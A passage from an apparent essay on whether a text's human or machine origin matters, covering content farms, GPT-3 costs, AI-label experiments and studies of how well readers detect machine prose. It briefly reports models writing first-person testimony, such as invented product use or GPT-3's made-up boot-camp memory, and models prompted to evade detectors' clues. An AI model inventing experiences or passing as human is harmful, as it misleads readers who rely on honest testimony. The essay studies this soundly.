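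Their best-known figure, 57.1%, is the share of sentences in this collection that belong to groups covering three or more languages. It is easily mistaken for the share of the web that is machine-translated, but the collection excludes sentences without a translation. A sentence that appears in eight languages also counts eight times, which is how 37.5% of the groups contain 57.1% of the sentences. Among all English sentences in the crawl, 9.4% had a translation, and many of those were presumably the originals.

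Thompson and colleagues inferred from the lower quality of text available in many languages that it was machine translated. On an automatic measure of quality, translations of text available in two languages scored 74.5 on average, and those of text available in eight or more scored 68.3. Such machine translations make up a large fraction of the web text in languages with little text online.

Translated web text offers more evidence about filler. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" accounted for 22.5% of those with a translation in one other language and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. The researchers searched for 100 such sentences and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, and six tips for new boat owners. They saw no sign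 that the articles had been translated into English, and suspected that publishers had produced them in English for advertising revenue and then translated them in bulk.

These are close to the subjects Porr chose for his blog. Sentences that appeared in more languages were also easier for GPT-2 to predict, even among sentences of similar length. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring Hanson's babbling on the web. It shows that predictable, low-effort advice was plentiful before GPT-3, but not what share of English web prose it made up.

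### Where the argument goes too far

All of this evidence comes from places where filler makes money. Demand Media chose topics for their advertising value, Bevendorff and colleagues searched for products, and Thompson and colleagues examined sentences that someone had translated. None of them measured how much of all web prose is filler. Affiliate links appeared on only 2.35% of the popular English pages in ClueWeb22, and not every page with such a link is bad. So it is fair to say that "much web prose" is poor in product search results, but less obviously fair for the web as a whole.

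Even if the average quality of web writing were low, a great deal of it would still be good. The Epicurious recipe was on the same web as the eHow one. Dickson thought the points people made in the Hacker News comments were much more interesting than the GPT-3 post they were discussing, and those comments are also ordinary web prose, written by unpaid people. A decline in how well people write is therefore a poor explanation for why GPT-3's post reached the top of the forum, since people were writing better things underneath it.

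Dickson also offers a false choice in concluding that the episode shows how poor human writing is, "not how good AI writing is". If a text passes among filler, it is at least as hard to notice as filler. We can't tell from the blog whether the text is no better than filler or good enough to pass among much better writing.

How much passing matters also depends on the reader. Someone killing time with a post about productivity loses little by skimming it, but a reader deciding whether a blender's motor base can go under the tap needs the answer to be true, and has reason to read as carefully as Constantin did on her second reading of the unicorn story. The usual filler wasn't good enough for that reader, so machine text that is merely no worse isn't good enough either.

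The Blog Herald accepts that origin matters in some cases, and objects to undisclosed machine text in pieces that claim to be first-person reporting, a clinician's medical advice, or a review of a product someone has tested. The exception for reviews is large, because product reviews supply much of the evidence that web prose is poor. Many of these reviews matter to readers only if a person really used the product.

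### Whether people have dropped the styles that machines copy

Hanson ended *Better Babblers* by predicting that as machines learned to babble, people would try to set themselves apart by talking in other ways. They might put more value on talk that makes deep sense, develop distinctive personal styles, or rely on irony and references that only insiders understand.

Most of the evidence on this so far concerns single words in academic papers. ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, including "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked such words in the abstracts of scientific preprints, papers posted before peer review. People pointed out the overuse of "delve" in early 2024, and the word soon became much less common. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which was already common in science, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that some researchers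 had begun to select or edit ChatGPT's output.

That looks like Hanson's forecast coming true, but it could also be that newer models use "delve" less. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to match their own style. "Delve" didn't appear in any of the texts, including the model's drafts. The participants cut every instance of "dive" and "endeavor", but each had appeared fewer than ten times. They only occasionally removed other words associated with AI.

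Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. Words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then faded. The overall vocabulary became more varied, which might suggest that authors were developing more distinctive styles. The papers also became denser and harder to read, but that shift began before their authors could have used AI models.

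Other habits that people associate with machines, such as using the em dash, have also spread. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with an em dash in their discussion section roughly tripled after language models became widely available, reaching almost one in five in 2025. This suggests that researchers were not generally trying to avoid sounding like a machine.

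Speech is closer to what Hanson had in mind, and the evidence on speech points the other way. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of ChatGPT had become more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. People seem to have been picking up ChatGPT's vocabulary, at least in that setting.

Hanson predicted a change in how people think and talk. An author can delete "delve" and every other suspicious word from a babbling text without changing either, and the text will still be babble. The word counts therefore give his forecast weak support at best. They also come from researchers, who may behave quite differently from people paid $15 to write about blenders.

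## The case that it still matters whether a person wrote a text

There are five main arguments for caring about a text's origin as well as its quality. The reply that readers should simply judge the text mostly defeats some of these arguments, but not all of them.

### Cost and volume

OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 in October 2020. The Next Web reported that $100 a month bought 2 million tokens, or 5 cents per 1,000 tokens, and that customers who needed more paid 8 cents per 1,000. According to OpenAI's *Language models*, 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, so 1,000 words took about 1,333 tokens and cost 6.7 cents at the 5-cent rate. Demand Media's rate, as O'Brien reported it in the Los Angeles Times, comes to $37.50 per 1,000 words. In 2026 OpenAI was still selling a replacement for the original GPT-3, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* prices at $2 per million tokens.

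| Writer | Price | Cost of 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Media freelancer, 2010 | $15 per 400 words | $37.50 |
| GPT-3 within the monthly allowance, 2020 | 5 cents per 1,000 tokens | 6.7 cents |
| GPT-3 beyond the allowance, 2020 | 8 cents per 1,000 tokens | 10.7 cents |
| davinci-002, 2026 | 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens | 0.27 cents |

The freelancer cost about 560 times as much as GPT-3 did at launch, and about 14,000 times as much as its replacement, davinci-002, does now. A publisher today would probably want a newer, more expensive model, but even at a hundred times the price of davinci-002, 1,000 words would cost 27 cents.

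Demand Media illustrates the difference in cost for a whole company. In 2010 Fortune put its output at about 20,000 items a month, well below the 4,000 a day in Roth's account. If all 20,000 had been 400-word articles at $15 each, the writers would have cost $300,000 a month. Those 8 million words come to about 10.7 million tokens, slightly more than the 10 million that OpenAI's $400 plan covered, according to Tech Monitor (2020).

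These sums leave out the cost of having someone read the output. At $9 an hour, roughly what Spangler earned, ten minutes of reading costs $1.50, more than twenty times the launch price of generating 1,000 words. The price is worrying mainly because a publisher has to skip the reading to get the full saving, whereas at least one person had to look at an article when it cost $15.

GPT-3 brought the price of readable text down to about what spammers already paid for text that few people would read. The quality-first reply is that text was already nearly free. An advertisement cited by Zhang and colleagues offered to spin (automatically reword) and post 500 articles for $5, or one cent each, while a 400-word article from GPT-3 cost 2.7 cents at launch. But spun articles contain phrases like "laundering the pitcher by palm", so few people read far into them.

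A better version of the reply is that volume does harm only when the pages are bad. This seems right for articles, but not for the political comments that worried DiResta. Someone who posts a thousand comments under a thousand names misleads readers about how many people hold a view, even if every comment is well argued.

### Testimony

"I used this blender for a month and the jug never leaked" claims that something happened. If nobody used the blender, the sentence is false, however well it is written. GPT-3 wrote sentences like this on Porr's blog, where the narrator remembered a Marine boot camp.

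If an owner and a program write the same review, word for word, only the owner's is true, and even a careful reader can't tell them apart. This is a problem for Drozd's claim that it doesn't matter how anyone arrived at the right text.

A defender of the quality-first view can answer that truth was always one of the tests of quality, so the program's review fails on quality. That is fair, but it mostly concedes that authorship matters, because the only way to apply the test is to find out whether a person wrote the review.

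The more common reply is that people make things up too, and affiliate commissions give them a reason to. A former Demand Media writer told MediaShift that she knew she was "writing crap", and that she hoped nobody would read her advice on making gin at home because they would probably poison themselves. She was giving bad advice rather than inventing an experience, but her account shows that people paid by the piece will publish things they don't believe.

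It still matters whether a person wrote a review, even though a human author doesn't guarantee that it's true. Some reviews by people are true and some are false, and a reader can sometimes tell which by asking the reviewer a question or looking at their other reviews. When a model writes "I used this for a month" without a user's notes to work from, there is no experience for a reader to check. A model can still produce a truthful summary of what owners have reported, as long as it isn't written as if by one of them.

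AI-edited text shows that the source of the claims matters, rather than the wording. If the owner of a jug dictates clumsy notes and a model tidies them up, the review is as true as the notes were. But if the owner writes that the jug didn't leak and the model adds "even with hot soup", the review now includes a claim the owner never tested. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) makes the same distinction between prompts that restyle a post and prompts that add content. Added content can make a post seem more credible even though nobody has verified it, because readers can't tell where it came from.

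The testimony argument therefore applies mainly to texts that report an experience, and has little bearing on others, such as an explanation of how to work out a percentage. It gives readers a reason to ask whether someone had the experience, which they can't learn from a label saying only that AI was involved.

### Origin as a cheap clue

Checking every claim on a page is slow, and most readers never do it. For them, knowing whether a person wrote the page might be a useful shortcut for judging its accuracy. It tells little more to someone who has already checked every claim.

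How useful it is to know whether a person wrote a page depends on the error rates and on how many pages are machine-written. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of all pages are machine-written, and that 30% of those and 20% of human-written pages contain a serious error. Of 1,000 pages, 75 of the 250 machine-written ones and 150 of the 750 human-written ones would have an error, for a total of 225. A reader who doesn't know a page's origin should therefore put the chance of a serious error at 22.5%. Learning that a machine wrote the page raises that chance to 30%, while learning that a person wrote it lowers it to 20%.

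Both changes are small. Either way, the page is probably fine, but a reader with something at stake should still check it. Knowing that a person wrote the page provides hardly any reassurance, because people wrote most of the pages in the example.

Now suppose the reader does a quick check that catches 80% of serious errors and raises no false alarms. A machine-written page that passes still has a 15 in 190 chance of containing a serious error, or about 8%. For a human-written page, the chance is 30 in 630, or about 5%. The check cuts the gap from ten percentage points to three, and a perfect check would remove it.

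Knowing whether a machine wrote a page is more useful to someone who has to decide which pages to check. An editor with time to check 100 pages will catch about 18 errors by picking pages at random and about 24 by picking only machine-written ones, a third more for the same work.

Someone who puts quality first can reply that readers usually have better clues than whether a person wrote the text. Suppose that careless publishers make serious errors on 35% of their pages and careful ones on 10%, whether they use people or machines. If 80% of machine pages and 40% of human pages come from careless publishers, the overall error rates are again 30% for machine pages and 20% for human pages. Machine pages have more errors here only because more of them come from careless publishers, so a reader who knows which kind of publisher a page came from learns nothing more about its likely errors from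 knowing whether a person wrote it.

That could easily be the case, since the cheapest text appeals most to publishers who care least. Even so, knowing whether a person wrote a text helps readers who have never heard of the site, as is common for those arriving from a search engine. It only helps if they can find out, though, and a detector's flag isn't conclusive.

### What readers want

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that most Americans think it is important to be able to tell AI content from human content. Of about 5,000 adults, 76% called it extremely or very important, and 12% felt confident that they could do it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*. Search Engine Journal's headline goes a little beyond the survey question, since people may want to be able to tell without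 wanting a label on everything.

News readers seem wary too. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). Yet 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, so at least a quarter of respondents must have used it without being comfortable with fully AI-made news. Only 24% had seen an AI label in the past week (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026).

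Experiments can show whether a label changes what people think of a text. The cleanest ones give everyone the same text and vary only the stated author. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of British adults a mock BBC article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

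In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), Americans read messages arguing for little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that a human policy expert wrote them, told others that an expert AI model did, and told others nothing about the author. The other two sources are about creative writing. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used two stories of about 200 words by Anthropic's model Claude. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans with poems and stories by ChatGPT.

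| Source | Participants | Effect of an AI label on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | Judged accuracy fell by 0.163 on a five-point scale |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | No significant change in persuasion, judged accuracy or willingness to share |
| Todasco and Cesare | 254 | No significant change in ratings |
| Michigan Ross | about 27,000 | Ratings fell by 6.2% on average |

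The results disagree less than they seem to. Todasco and Cesare's participants rated the stories 4.72 out of 7 on average when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named Claude. A 6.2% fall would have been 0.29 points, and theirs was 0.20. With 254 people, they couldn't distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, which is odd if readers prefer human authors, but that difference could also be chance.

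In the study of policy messages, reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, though the true difference could plausibly be anything from nearly three points smaller to almost one point larger. Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, so an unlabelled text is a poor substitute for one that readers believe a person wrote.

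All these effects are small, and the other two studies found no significant effect, so the claim in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) that knowing about AI "consistently reduces" people's evaluations is too strong. But the two studies don't refute the 13 earlier experiments that the claim partly rests on. In those experiments, which had more than 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use lowered trust even among people who already suspected it.

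The results varied even within the 16 creative-writing experiments. The *Online Appendix* describes one with 2,755 participants in which the AI label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In another, the penalty from the label was smaller on some measures when the characters were aliens. But Michigan Ross reports that nothing the researchers tried reliably removed the penalty, including presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and the AI.

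Labels have a much larger effect on how much work people think went into a text. Todasco and Cesare's participants typically guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write if the label named a person and 6 minutes if it named Claude. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. In two of the ChatGPT experiments, the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much effort readers thought the author had made. Perceived lack of effort may therefore explain much of the penalty, though people who dislike a story may instead assume that nobody worked hard on it.

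Experiments that hold the text constant can measure the effect of the label but not the quality of the text, as Raj told PsyPost about his own. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) measures both by varying the true source and the label independently. Trust was highest, at 3.92, for machine-written information with a human label. An AI label lowered that to 3.78, which was still above the 3.56 for human-written information with the same label.

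A reader who can't check an article and believes that machines make more mistakes is right to trust it a little less after seeing the label. Wang and colleagues found that judged accuracy fell by 4% of the scale, which is about what such a reader might show. Someone who cares only about quality will call it prejudice to like a text less because of its label, and will say that telling readers the origin makes them worse judges. That may be true of the health information, if it was accurate. We can't tell from the experiment whether people were being prejudiced or sensible.

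Familiarity with AI may weaken the effect. Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect on judged accuracy was 0.16 points smaller for them. People have also had much more practice with AI since these studies. The British survey dates from mid-2024, the survey on policy messages from July 2024, and the ChatGPT experiments from March 2023 to June 2024.

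For fiction and personal essays, the charge of prejudice is weaker, because enjoyment isn't a prediction that can turn out wrong. A reader may want to spend an evening with something another person thought worth writing, just as many people want to know whether their eggs came from caged hens even if they couldn't taste the difference. A label that spoils the story for this reader still gives them information they wanted. Readers seem to want such information even if it somewhat lowers their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of their 40 participants preferred detailed notes on how a newsroom had used AI, despite a trade-off between transparency and trust.

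### Training data

Companies that build language models have their own reason to care whether a person wrote a text, because the web is still the largest source of their training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that as machine text spreads on the web, older models increasingly shape the conventions, style and norms of newer ones. They infer this from how much machine text they found on web pages, and did not measure what newer models had learned from those pages.

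When models are trained on text written by other models, rare things may disappear. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in one human sentence in 1,000, and a model has learned to use it exactly that often. Someone generates 1,000 sentences with this model and trains a second model on nothing else. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of those sentences contains the phrase. If none does, the second model can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the second one's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they can still lose rarer things. In a set of a billion sentences, the chance of losing something that appears once in a billion is also 37%.

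Common settings for choosing each next word make this worse by removing less likely words before anyone trains on the text. Ippolito and colleagues, for example, had GPT-2 choose only from the 40 most likely words at each step.

Those who put quality first can reply that model builders can filter for quality and ignore origin, as OpenAI did with Common Crawl for GPT-3. Model output can even be useful in training, as it was when people ranked outputs to train InstructGPT. Mixing in human text also helps, since it can restore phrases lost when models train on model output.

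But this kind of filter checks one page at a time, so it can't measure how varied the whole collection is. A million competent articles on storing a blender could all pass, and a model trained on them would still learn only one way to write about blenders. Someone building a training set who knows which pages people wrote can make sure it includes enough of them.

### Which arguments need machine text to be worse

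The argument from errors depends on machine-written pages being less accurate than human ones. If both contained serious errors equally often, knowing whether a person wrote a page wouldn't change a reader's estimate of its accuracy, and if machine pages contained fewer, the same reasoning would favour them. Most of the argument from cost also depends on quality, because readers would welcome cheap pages if they were good. The exception is when readers treat the number of texts as a sign of how many people agree, because then it matters whether people wrote them even if the pages are good.

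The argument from testimony doesn't depend on the quality of the text, since a well-written review of a blender that nobody used is still false. Neither does the argument from readers' wishes, at least for readers who want to hear from a person and aren't using "human" to mean "good". The training-data argument partly depends on quality. It holds even if no single machine-written page is worse than a human one, but only if machine text as a whole is less varied.

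## Whether readers can tell machine prose from ordinary web prose

A reader who wants a blender review from someone who has used the blender needs to know whether a person wrote it, and the easiest way to find out would be to recognise machine prose by reading it. In experiments, people have done anywhere from no better than guessing to almost perfectly at this. But most of the experiments compared machine prose with news or magazine articles, and the dispute over Porr's blog is about whether machine prose stands out among ordinary web writing.

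### The first experiments

In the quiz by Brown and colleagues, readers were 52% accurate at telling GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones. The articles were about 200 words long, and the readers knew that a machine had written some of them.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2021), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, compared text from GPT-2 with a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship. They gave three sizes of the model the first sentence or two of the story, had each write the rest, and asked people how credible each version was. People found the smallest model's text much less credible than the original, but found the text from the two larger models about as credible, and in one case more so. These ratings don't show whether people could tell that a machine wrote the text, because the question was about the story's credibility, not who wrote it.

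*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers could tell if a person or a machine wrote a passage. Each of 780 online workers in the United States judged five passages of a little over 100 words. The human passages were stories from Reddit, local news and recipes from the web. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine passages came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

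The workers' explanations were mostly about spelling, grammar and style. One wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer". The explanations often contradicted each other, with some workers taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then gave brief training to another 1,170 workers. Some got written advice to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar. Some practised on three single passages and saw the answers, and others practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine passage. Practising on single passages helped most, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, and most of the gain was in stories.

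Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked more than 4,600 people whether a person or a machine had written self-descriptions like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. The participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. They took first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, but both were as common in the machine's profiles as in those people wrote. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, people also expected human text to be more grammatical than machine text, when it was less so.

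Readers who rely on a misleading clue can do worse than readers who guess. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the writer Max Read discusses an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people correctly identified whether a poem was written by a person or a machine only 46.6% of the time. People who see no difference should score about 50%, so a score reliably below that suggests that they do see a difference but mislabel which is which.

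Readers who misjudge machine prose might improve quickly if someone corrected them. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the machine's easier to read about 70% of the time, but they tended to assume the more readable text was the human one. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right made this mistake less often.

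### Readers who use chatbots to write

The best results come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles in five batches of 60, half written by people and half by models. The human articles came from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic. The models wrote articles of similar length under the same titles and subtitles. The readers judged whether a person or a model wrote each article and explained their answer in a paragraph.

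Four readers who didn't use language models for writing identified 57% of the machine articles in the first batch, but they also mislabeled 52% of the human ones as machine-written. This was close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five other readers often used models to write or edit, and they received no training or feedback. Their majority vote was correct for 299 of the 300 articles.

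The researchers found the first of the five by luck, when one reader in a mixed group scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who also did well. This is good evidence that the skill is real and related to experience, but it doesn't show how common the skill is, even among people who use chatbots every day.

A majority vote is also more accurate than a single reader's judgment, which is all that someone reading a blog alone has. Averaged over all five batches, a single expert identified 87% of the machine articles and mistook 6% of the human ones for machine-written, or about 91% correct overall. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least three of them will be right 99% of the time (10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991).

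For the last batch, Russell and colleagues asked the experts which clues they used and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. Four of the five experts still identified at least 87% of the articles. The fifth, who had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, missed all of these articles, which used plenty of both.

### Which clues the experts used

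Experts and non-experts often drew different conclusions from the same features. Non-experts suspected any fancy word, while experts knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts took correct sentences as a sign of a human writer, but experts knew that people make more mistakes than machines. Non-experts also took any neutral tone as a sign of a machine, so they mistook the work of many human journalists for machine prose.

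The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They noticed lists of exactly three items, the pattern "it's not just this, it's this", quotations in which every speaker sounded the same, and vaguely optimistic endings. They often pointed out that human writers keep using "says", while models switch between words like "notes" and "explains". Only one of the five noticed the recurring names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an Emily or a Sarah.

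The five experts relied on different clues, which helps explain why their combined vote was so accurate. None of the clues is conclusive. When experts mistook a human article for machine writing, it was often because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Lists of such words also go out of date, as happened with "delve". Still, three of the four experts who had never used Claude identified at least 97% of its articles, so their skill wasn't limited to recognizing one model's habits.

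Some clues are structural. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts, all archived before ChatGPT came out, with posts that five recent models wrote from the same briefs. The typical machine post announced its thesis and structure before the first section, contrasted an outdated way of working with a modern one, and ended by restating or reframing the thesis. That ending was 65 percentage points more common in machine posts than in human ones. Human posts were more often short and more often mentioned specific dates.

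A careful reader could look for all of these clues. Two people who answered 20 questions about such clues in 12 posts agreed 94% of the time. Madler, who works for a company in the field, used the answers to check software and didn't test whether readers could use the clues to identify the author.

### Why the results differ

How well readers can spot machine prose depends a lot on their expertise. In July 2026 the search-marketing firm Dejan put a quiz online that showed players two short passages, one from a journalist's news story and one from a model's rewrite of it. Players got 64% of the first 1,636 answers right (Petrovic, 2026, *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*). Among those who finished at least two rounds of ten, scores ranged from 45% to 100%, and one player got 86 out of 90.

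Petrovic also reports 18 perfect rounds, when guessing would have produced 0.14 on average. At least nine came from three players: the one who made only four mistakes in nine rounds, and two who each got all 20 answers right. So the perfect rounds show that a few people were very good at the task, but not that many were.

Two groups who read for a living did only somewhat better than chance at recognizing machine prose. Their experience with AI was not tested. In a Columbia Journalism Review quiz on the openings of five news stories, about 1,500 people averaged 60%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German student theses. They correctly identified about 57% of the machine excerpts and 64% of the human ones. Knowing a type of text well apparently helps less than knowing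 how models write.

Time and motive probably matter too. Players of Petrovic's quiz were right 55% of the time when they answered in under five seconds and 75% when they took more than 40. This doesn't prove that reading for longer made them more accurate, because people who don't care may answer quickly and guess. But the best results came from people with a reason to read closely. Russell and colleagues paid $2 an article and required a written explanation, whereas Clark and colleagues paid 25 cents a passage. Longer texts also give readers more evidence, and *Language Model Behavior* reports that people identify machine text more easily in longer passages.

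Prose from a better model isn't always harder to recognise. GPT-3 was harder to recognise than GPT-2, but *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* found the opposite for two more recent models. Readers recognised 49% of the posts revised by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 37% of those revised by Gemma 3, a much smaller Google model. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't help. Readers recognised 45% of those posts, compared with 39% when the models were told only to refine the post.

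One possible reason is that GPT-3 imitated whatever text it was continuing, while chat models were trained on people's rankings and may have developed a distinct style. Someone who sees that style every day has a chance to learn to recognize it, which nobody had in 2020.

Readers may also be guessing who wrote a text from its content. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), when machines wrote the news, people recognised this for 58.6% of fake stories but only 44.6% of truthful ones. They may have suspected a machine whenever a story seemed false. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found no significant difference between readers' scores for human news and for news by six models. It reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people but also at least five items per person. These figures are inconsistent, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the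 result.

### What the machine text was up against

Readers' scores in a detection test depend on the human texts as much as on the machine ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers suspect a machine wrote 50% of machine posts, 45% of human filler and 10% of good human articles. In a test with equal numbers of machine posts and good articles, they would be right 70% of the time, the average of 50% and 90%. If filler replaced the good articles, the same readers would be right 52.5% of the time. A researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that readers can recognise machine prose, although they were mostly telling dull writing from good.

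Russell and colleagues chose their human articles partly because they were professionally written and proofread, and several of the experts' clues depend on that. The experts praised human articles for creative phrasing and convincing quotations, but a $15 article about storing a blender has neither. Other clues, such as the word "testament" or characters named Emily, might still work because nothing suggests that content-farm writers overused them, but nobody has tested the experts on content-farm articles.

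The two studies closest to ordinary web prose used product reviews and LinkedIn posts. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 50 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real customer reviews, chosen at random with their typos left in. OpenAI's model o1 wrote the other half, with instructions to vary the length, use slang occasionally and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants correctly identified whether a review was real or machine-written 50.8% of the time. Those who knew language models well did no better than the others.

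The participants seem to have been looking for reviews that were too good to be true. They tended to suspect reviews with high star ratings, which helped them catch machine reviews that praised a product but also made them doubt real reviews from satisfied customers. The reviews were very short, averaging 36 words for the real ones and 66 for the machine-written ones, so participants had little else to judge. Customer reviews also differ from affiliate copy, since most customers have no reason to write for a search engine.

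The LinkedIn experiment used six real posts from before 2020, four of them about marketing or news, and versions that a model had edited rather than written from scratch. The 214 participants gave the right answer 49.1% of the time, the wrong one 37.7% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know. The researchers describe this as close to chance.

Participants could see some difference between the posts. They said AI was involved in 43% of the AI-revised posts but only 22% of the untouched ones. Their overall score was low because three-quarters of the posts were AI-revised, and participants tended to assume a human author when unsure. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%.

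We can avoid this problem by comparing how often people suspect each kind of text of being machine-written. A wider gap between the last two columns in this table means readers were better at telling the two kinds apart.

| Source | Human texts | Machine or AI-edited texts suspected | Human texts suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3 | Reddit stories, local news, recipes | 36% | 36% |
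| Lecturers in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | Thesis-style academic prose | 57% | 36% |
| Russell and colleagues, non-experts | Edited journalism | 57% | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues, average expert | Edited journalism | 87% | 6% |
| Meng and colleagues | Customer reviews | 36% | 34% |
| *Perceived Trust and Transparency* | LinkedIn posts | 43% | 22% |

Bad human writing alone can't explain most readers' failures in these tests. Non-experts could barely tell machine articles from professional journalism, while people did better with LinkedIn posts. If the quality of the human text decided the results, the edited journalism would have been easier to distinguish. The experiments differ in readers, models and length, so they can't isolate the effect of the human text.

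Madler's comparison matched each human post with five machine versions. The human post had the most unusual structure of the six, as measured by software, in 86% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance. This also counts against the idea that commercial web writing is too uniform for machine posts to stand out. However, the human posts came from companies with real products to sell, and a content farm's output may be more uniform.

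### Noticing without being asked

Everyone in these tests knew that AI might have been involved, at least by the time they judged the text. Web readers usually get no such warning, and most blog readers aren't checking who wrote a post, just as Constantin's skimmers weren't checking for contradictions.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and describe their impression of the sender. Some learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest learned nothing about its origin, and their impressions were almost identical to those of people who knew that a person had written it. They weren't suspicious of an ordinary email, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

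The emails were imaginary, and the experiment measured opinions of the sender, so some people may have suspected AI without minding. But the result fits what happened on Porr's blog, where a few commenters guessed the truth and others talked about their own productivity. It also suggests that the LinkedIn figures overstate how often people would notice AI in a real feed, where nobody asks them to look for it.

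Some readers notice when AI has written a book, or think they do. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books three stars or fewer, and 4.4% of them complained that AI had written the book. The figure was 35% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books, where reviewers had better evidence than prose style, including authors who didn't seem to exist and machine-made pictures.

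Nobody knows how many of these complaints were correct. Some reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which people also produce. The figures come only from dissatisfied customers, so they don't measure what share of all readers noticed anything. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half its critical reviews mentioned AI.

### The experiment that is missing

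No experiment so far has compared current machine posts with both human filler and good human posts while also testing readers with and without a warning. Such an experiment would need three versions of each post under the same title: one by a model, one by a content farm or similar publisher, and one by a careful writer who knew the subject.

The human posts should date from before GPT-3, so that nobody could have used it to write them. Readers could recognize these posts by their age, so the models would have to write as if in the same year. Deleting every date would be simpler, but specific dates help distinguish human posts. Several current models should write the machine posts, and the researchers should use the first output for each post. Separate judges who don't know where the human posts came from should sort them into filler and good posts by checking whether they are accurate and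 useful.

Fifty titles would be better than six because, in the LinkedIn study, which post people saw affected their ratings far more than whether AI had revised it. The three versions should also be about the same length. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) paired human and machine restaurant reviews that differed by no more than 30 words. It also let participants say they were unsure, which keeps guesses out of the results.

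Half the readers would each get one post and an ordinary reason to read it, such as finding out how to clean a blender. They would then say what they thought of the post and its author, and the researchers would count how many suggested, without being asked, that a machine had written it. The other half would know from the start that some posts were machine-written, and would judge several posts.

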